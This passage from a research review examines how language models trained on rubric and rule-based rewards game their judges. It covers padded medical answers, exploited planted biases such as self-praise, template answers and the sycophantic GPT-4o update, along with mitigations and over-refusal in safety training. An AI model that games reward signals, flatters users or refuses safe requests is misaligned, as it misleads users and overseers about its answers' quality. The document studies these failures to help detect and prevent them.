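The likely cause is how the rubrics distribute their weight. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the weighted share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

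The policy improved most on criteria that were easy to meet. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met rose from 26 to 60 percent after training, and a disclaimer fits almost any medical answer. The share for specific factual assertions, which make up half of the rubric weight, rose only from 21 to 34 percent.

Adding criteria may not correct the imbalance, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. Raising the weight of a general accuracy criterion would help more. In the Moon example, a weight above 1.0 would make the misleading paragraph lower the score. But the necessary weight depends on how many other criteria the policy can meet by writing longer answers.

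This evidence is less secure than the evidence about judge errors, because it depends on how the panel weighed the qualities of an answer. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy apparently made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The panel was instructed to rate accuracy by the number of errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but part of the result follows from it.

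People did not check the panel's overall verdicts either. The panel was compared with medical and science experts only on whether answers met individual criteria. On HealthBench, under physicians' criteria, the same policy scored much higher than the untrained model. The two tests give conflicting results on whether the policy improved, and people would have to read both sets of answers to resolve the conflict.

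When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 percent of their weight to avoidance. However, the difference must come from the questions themselves, because the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the ratings were made without them.

Overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell in all four runs. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore limited the loss of overall quality as well as the number of wrong credits. Each setting had only one run, so chance may account for part of these differences.

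### Biases planted in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a judge will make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

training reward = rubric score + α · b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α was 0.5. The four features were particular words, phrases that wish the reader well, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

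The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with one bias at a time, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the training reward rose while the rubric score fell or leveled off. The exceptions were good wishes on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. They suspect that the policy rarely produced these features in those runs, so it had little chance to discover the bonus.

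Hacking began at very different times. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good answer from the first 60 steps contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
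| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy took longer to exploit features that were less common in good answers. A plausible reason is that training on the rubric score also makes features common in good answers appear more often, so the policy earns the bonus for them more often. Six runs are weak evidence for a general rule, but short tests can miss this kind of exploitation. In four of the runs it began after step 100, where the policy experiments with RM-NLHF and EnGRICH stopped.

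Discovering a bias and exploiting it fully are separate problems for a policy. After hacking began, most features spread quickly, but the fixed layout spread slowly. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the layout 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time. A more capable policy might exploit such a bias faster.

Hacking also made the policies less capable. The policy trained on HealthBench without a planted bias scored 47.4 on that benchmark, up from 42.8 before training, while the one trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias. Holistic judges can evidently fail to penalize behavior that a reference is supposed to catch, which is another reason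 to be cautious about verdicts from panels of models.

The planted bonus of 0.5 was large, equal to the rubric score above which Wang and colleagues counted a task as successful. Natural biases are probably weaker, and several may act at once. The unmodified rubric score also came from a language model, so it may have its own biases.

### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share f of the rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt within a step share the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge already assesses every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

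Its effect comes from noise. Let c_k be the amount that criterion k adds to an answer's lead over the other answers in its group. If the method removes each criterion independently with probability f, then over many random selections

average lead = (1 − f) · Σ c_k

variance of the lead = f · (1 − f) · Σ c_k²

The factor 1 − f shrinks every answer's lead by the same proportion, and GRPO removes such common factors when it standardizes rewards within a group. But the variance depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose one answer leads by 1 because of a single criterion, and another because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The model should therefore learn more slowly from advantages that depend on one criterion.

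Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation. It also suggests that a template satisfying many generic criteria at once would still earn a fairly steady reward, and that leaving out some criteria can't make up for one the rubric lacks. In the Moon example, a rubric that never mentions accuracy would reward the misleading paragraph whenever the selected criteria include either of the two that the paragraph newly meets.

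The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger reference judge. The policies trained on RubricHub, and every 20 steps both judges graded the policies' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun.

| Qwen3 policy | Criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
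|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | none | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| | about 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| | about 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | none | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| | about 30% | 23.9 | 47.0 |
| | about 50% | 26.2 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | none | 16.3 | 34.4 |
| | about 30% | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| | about 50% | 16.3 | 37.8 |

In every case, at least one version with dropout beat ordinary training. The gains were mostly small in medicine and larger in science. The medical figures are also uncertain, because when Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter run with half of the criteria removed, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. Most other settings were run only once.

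Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. Its best score under ordinary training was 67.5, well above the late average of 57.4 with dropout. A developer who could consult the reference judge regularly would therefore gain more by stopping ordinary training near the peak than by using dropout. The peak was slightly higher with dropout, at 69.8, but that may be chance.

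At step 600, the training judge accepted 88 to 90 percent of the science criteria for the largest policy, with or without dropout. The reference judge accepted 46 percent after ordinary training and 53 percent after training with dropout that removed half of the criteria. So even with dropout, the training judge wrongly credited about a third of the criteria. Ordinary training also led the policy to produce templates full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and by the end every science answer reached the maximum length.

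How the method chooses criteria matters too. In medicine, removing 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed produced an even lower score, perhaps because this concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice in different words. Removing half of the criteria at random removes both copies only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole, so both copies disappear about half of the time. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of model size and subject. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two medical runs at 4 billion parameters.

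All these scores count how many criteria the reference judge accepts. They are evidence that dropout reduces undeserved credit, but they do not show whether dropout prevents the loss of accuracy and focus that occurs when a rubric is incomplete.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A better rubric might prevent some of that loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats two steps:

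1. **Attack.** A language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but seriously fails the task, and describes the fault. The attack succeeds if a judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, who doesn't see the rubric, confirms the fault.
2. **Repair.** A language model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain intact.

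Rubric revision stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric requires only that an answer name the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers in nine sets of test pairs.

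| Method of writing the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 70.1% |
| Faults described, but no bad answers written | 71.7% |
| Answers written, but without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The method needs concrete examples of bad answers. When the model only imagined possible faults, some repairs apparently penalized good answers, and the revised rubrics were less accurate on difficult chat questions than the unrevised ones. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so longer rubrics do not explain the method's improvement.

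The repaired criteria also spell out the facts a judge needs, which may reduce judge errors as well as omissions. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 63.4 to 71.5 percent. But if a criterion contains a factual error, training would reward responses that repeat it.

Yang and colleagues then trained three Qwen policies on 2,000 user questions. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics scored higher than those trained with other generated rubrics on 13 of 15 measures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.9 percent before training to 33.6 percent with the repaired rubrics. It reached 30.2 percent with the unrevised rubrics and 32.4 percent with the best competing method.

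These results show that the repaired rubrics are better training signals, but not that they withstand long optimization. Training lasted only about 47 updates, or three passes through 2,000 questions in batches of 128. In the Scale AI medical run that used GPT-4o mini as the judge and batches of about the same size, the panel's score was still rising at step 200. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence about hacking as indirect, and they report no curve of training reward against a reference.

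By default, the method uses the same language model to write the attacks, confirm the faults and repair the rubric, so a false claim that the model classifies as true is unlikely to be caught at any stage.

### What written criteria make visible

Rubrics do not prevent gaming, but they make one kind much easier to detect. When a judge gives undeserved credit, it does so for a specific criterion, so a stronger judge or a person can check whether the answer meets that criterion. An inflated score from an ordinary reward model is harder to check because it is not tied to a specific criterion. The stronger judge in the Rubric Dropout experiments cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is too expensive for every answer but affordable for periodic samples.

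*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a check that needs no outside judge. The researchers add the rubric to the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log P(answer given prompt) − log P(answer given prompt and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's answers become more like those it would give if shown the rubric. In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

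Training logs can also reveal gaming. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training and looks for features that spread as the reward rises. They gave it the rubrics and total scores but did not tell it which bias they had planted. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 4 to 16 steps in five of the six runs with hacking, and by 82 steps in the other. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison did not include runs without hacking, so it does not measure false alarms.

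Omissions from the rubric are harder to detect, because every check based on the rubric has the same omissions. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model. Developers who train on rubrics therefore still need the holistic comparisons that rubrics were meant to replace, preferably made by people and repeated during training.

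The rubric scores rose while the reference scores peaked and fell, a pattern much like the overoptimization curve for preference-trained rewards. But none of these four studies trained a policy on an ordinary preference-based reward model for comparison, so it remains unclear which kind of reward fails sooner or loses more quality.

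## What developers report from systems they trained and deployed

Developers have used finer-grained feedback alongside preferences to train large chatbots since at least 2022. Their reports describe systems that are closer to real products than those in most academic experiments, but developers seldom change one part of the training at a time, so the effect of the feedback format is hard to isolate.

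### Sparrow: a label for each rule

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions and can look up evidence on the web. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and collected two kinds of feedback. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In the other, a rater tried to lead the chatbot into breaking one rule, then said whether it had.

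The developers trained a preference reward model on the choices and a rule model on the verdicts. The rule model takes a dialogue and the text of one rule as input and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. A single model can therefore cover every rule, whereas Wu and colleagues needed a separate model for each category of error.

In reinforcement learning, the reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, with both first brought to a common scale, plus automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. The policy received it once, at the end of each reply. The best version of Sparrow also wrote eight candidate replies to each message and showed the one with the highest value of

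sigmoid(preference score − average preference score) × (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_n)^(1/n)

where r_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. Suppose the rule model is certain that a reply follows 22 rules but gives it only a 1 percent chance of following the last. The ordinary average used in training falls from 1 to 0.96, while the geometric average in this formula falls to 0.82. Both formulas weight the rules equally, so a threat costs no more than unwanted financial advice.

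Glaese and colleagues ran one test that comes close to isolating the effect of feedback format. Two people labeled each of 538 dialogues in which raters had tried to get the model to break specific rules. The researchers then trained two classifiers on 70 percent of the dialogues, one using the separate label for each rule and the other using only whether the dialogue broke any rule. They tested both on predicting whether the remaining dialogues broke any rule.

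| Training data | Separate rule labels, ROC-AUC | One overall label, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All training dialogues | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of them | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier trained on rule labels did better with half the data than the one trained on overall safety labels did with all of it. However, the classifiers differed in design. The one trained on rule labels read the text of each rule and answered yes or no, as a language model would, while the other had a new output layer that had to learn the meaning of "unsafe" from fewer than 400 examples. The test set contained only about 160 dialogues. Because the comparison was with safety labels, the result does not show that rule labels work better than preferences.

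People also agreed more when they judged specific rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether a dialogue broke any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 for whether it broke a general rule against harmful statements. But when raters probed for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.

Sparrow broke a rule in 8 percent of conversations designed to make it do so. Training on preferences alone made its replies much more popular but also increased violations, and adding the rule reward reduced them. Glaese and colleagues suggest that Sparrow still broke some rules often partly because many of the people who compared replies had never worked on the rule tasks and may have preferred rule-breaking replies without realizing it. Better instructions for the comparisons might therefore have achieved some of the same improvement as the rule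 reward. The rules were only a test set, which the researchers say would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

### Llama 2: two reward models trained on comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta still collected pairwise comparisons, more than a million of them, but trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta reasoned that the two qualities sometimes conflict and that a single model may struggle to judge both.

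The annotators also said how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-point scale. Meta used this by subtracting a margin m in the usual loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_other − m)

The margin is larger for clearer preferences. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so adding the margin makes training push the scores further apart. Meta found that the margin could make the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

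The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, "significantly better" only | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" only | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The helpfulness and safety models each did best on their own subject, which Meta takes as a sign that separate models make the task easier. But these figures don't include a single model trained for both jobs. The helpfulness model comes closest, because half of its training data came from a mixture of safety comparisons and public datasets. It was only 1.7 points less accurate than the safety model on safety pairs overall, but 4.4 points less accurate on the clearest ones, which matter most.

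Meta combined the scores with a switch instead of a weighted sum:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

With this rule, high helpfulness cannot make up for low safety. An answer with a safety score of 0.10 and a helpfulness score of 0.95 receives 0.10, where an equally weighted average would give it 0.53. But the reward jumps at the threshold. With the same helpfulness score, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises the reward from 0.14 to 0.95, so a policy can greatly increase its reward by making answers just safe enough to pass. The threshold was also lenient. On Meta's test set, it caught only 55 percent of unsafe answers, though 89 percent of the answers below it were unsafe.

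On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score has no effect, which could encourage needless refusals. However, Meta made helpfulness comparisons about 10 percent of the safety model's training data and found that this especially helped the model choose between two safe answers.

### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that resembles a rubric added to an ordinary reward model. OpenAI breaks its policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each is true. These probabilities, φ_i, enter the reward with learned weights w_i:

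total reward = preference-trained score + Σ w_i · φ_i

The preference-trained score comes from a reward model that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, without any unsafe requests.

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer that complies. The written policy determines their order. The researchers then chose weights that minimized

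max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

averaged over all pairs, so a pair stops contributing once the better answer leads by at least 1. This avoids guessing how many points an apology is worth, but people still have to decide which answers are better when they write the policy. Weights set by hand generally led to more refusals of safe requests.

People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the instructions for the grading model. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on human safety data. Annotators who knew the policy well rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons. The results in the table come from members of the research team, who judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. F1 combines the two percentages.

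| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 ranking depends on treating unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests as equally bad. It places the policy with no safety training above the one trained on human safety data, although only the latter gave no unsafe answers. The advantage of the policy with rule-based rewards also looks smaller on public prompts. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it complied 99.5 percent of the time, 4 points more than the policy trained on human safety data. But on unsafe requests from real conversations, an independent classifier found unsafe content in 4.8 percent of its answers, compared with 1.2 percent for the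 policy trained on human data.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback format, because the two policies also differed in who judged the answers, which ideal answers they first learned to imitate, and how the reward accounted for safety. Some other experiments are more informative. When the researchers kept the synthetic ideal answers but removed the rule-based reward, safety improved only moderately over the helpful-only policy, so the rule-based reward had an effect of its own. When they removed the preference-trained score on safety prompts and kept only the rules, refusals of safe requests rose slightly. Adding rules to the reward model trained on human safety data cut such refusals by 16 percentage points.

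The first policy trained on the human data refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had written diverse answers as instructed, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the comparisons contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model then gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals as bad examples, and the results in the table come from the corrected data. A reward model can learn a rule from comparisons only if the pairs illustrate it, whereas a written rule against needless refusals penalizes them whenever the policy produces one.

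That advantage depends on the grader. Average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44 percent with the smallest of four grader models to 94 percent with the largest, and policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests. Mu and colleagues also warn that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays, and suggest leaving qualities like overall coherence to human preferences.

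OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The published experiments used a simplified example policy, so they do not measure how well the method worked in those products.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

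OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

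A thumbs-up is even coarser than a pairwise preference, because it doesn't compare the answer with another one. Users may click it because the answer was correct, because it was pleasant to read, or because it agreed with them. Such a signal can change a policy's behavior even if the other signals remain as accurate as before. As an invented example, suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its user-feedback score by 2, and the reward is a weighted average of the two. If user feedback has a weight of 0.3, flattery changes the reward by −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1. At a weight of 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and the policy learns to flatter.

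The incident is therefore good evidence that a broad measure of user approval can reward behavior developers do not want, but much weaker evidence that finer feedback would have prevented the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the problem. In some cases, memory made the flattery worse. OpenAI published no results for a model with only the thumbs signal added, and it did not say what kind of feedback its primary signal used. If the primary signal came from ordinary preferences, then one holistic signal had been limiting the effect of another.

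OpenAI's pre-release checks had a similar weakness. The new model generally did well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they favor much the same qualities as the new signal. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A rubric would also have missed it unless someone had included a criterion for it.

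### Kimi K2: rubrics as instructions for comparing answers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did write such a criterion. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), published in July 2025, describes a reward for tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing. The model serves as its own critic: it writes several answers to a prompt, then ranks them by comparing pairs with reference to three kinds of rubric:

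- **Core rubrics** cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and explaining why the answer itself is good. Moonshot includes them to prevent reward hacking.
- **Human-written rubrics** apply to particular kinds of instruction.

The ban on answers explaining their own merits targets the same kind of behavior as the self-praise bias Wang and colleagues planted in their CHERRL experiments.

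Kimi K2's critic uses the criteria as guidance to decide which answer is better overall, whereas the judges in most of the rubric experiments score each criterion separately. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, but the critic may still weigh them against its own judgment. Judging answers overall avoids fixed weights that are wrong for a particular prompt, but makes it harder to trace undeserved credit to one criterion.

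Moonshot still used preference data, first training the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment on these tasks would carry over to subjective ones. Moonshot credits the approach with broad improvements in creative writing, reasoning and understanding of users' intentions, but the report's account of the method includes no figures from a model trained without it.

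It acknowledges that the rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they favor direct answers and discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". Criteria written to prevent one fault can encourage another, much as inclusion criteria encouraged overlong medical answers in the rubric experiments.

Kimi K2's training also included a judge that checks each sentence for factual claims that the supplied material does not support. This is close to Wu and colleagues' factuality model, but the policy's training signal probably did not include the location of each error. Moonshot's training objective takes one reward for each answer, so the judge's findings would have to be combined into a single number. The model scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, a test of faithfulness to documents, but that score cannot be attributed to the judge because Moonshot changed too much else.

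Elsewhere in Kimi K2's training, Moonshot used rubrics only as a filter. It generated simulated tool-use tasks, each with a list of success criteria, and used a language model to discard attempts that did not meet them. It then trained Kimi K2 to imitate the remaining attempts. For instructions that a program could not verify, a language model judged compliance, and a further check tested for answers that falsely claimed to comply.

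### What developers keep and what they disclose

All of these developers still used preferences. DeepMind added rule labels to them, Meta used them for both of its reward models, and Moonshot used them to prepare its critic. OpenAI moved furthest away from them by replacing human safety comparisons with rules, but it kept preferences for helpfulness. This suggests that developers found finer feedback most useful for requirements they could write down. It does not prove that combining the two kinds of feedback works better than using either alone, since developers may also keep preference data because they have already paid for it.

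Outsiders can check little of this. Meta's million comparisons, OpenAI's production rules and the weights of its reward signals are private, and the developers ran most of the evaluations themselves. In some automated tests, OpenAI graded the policy with the same propositions it had used for training, although the researchers also used human judgments and independent classifiers. Developers also choose what to publish, and have more reason to describe methods that worked than methods they dropped. OpenAI's account of its failed GPT-4o update is a rare exception, published only after the failure had reached the public.

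A developer's research papers are not a reliable guide to how it trains its products. DeepSeek's generalist reward model, for example, is a research result and does not by itself show how the company trained its released chatbots. Production reports also go out of date quickly. Kimi K2's is more than a year old, and Moonshot may have since changed its rubrics and how it uses them.
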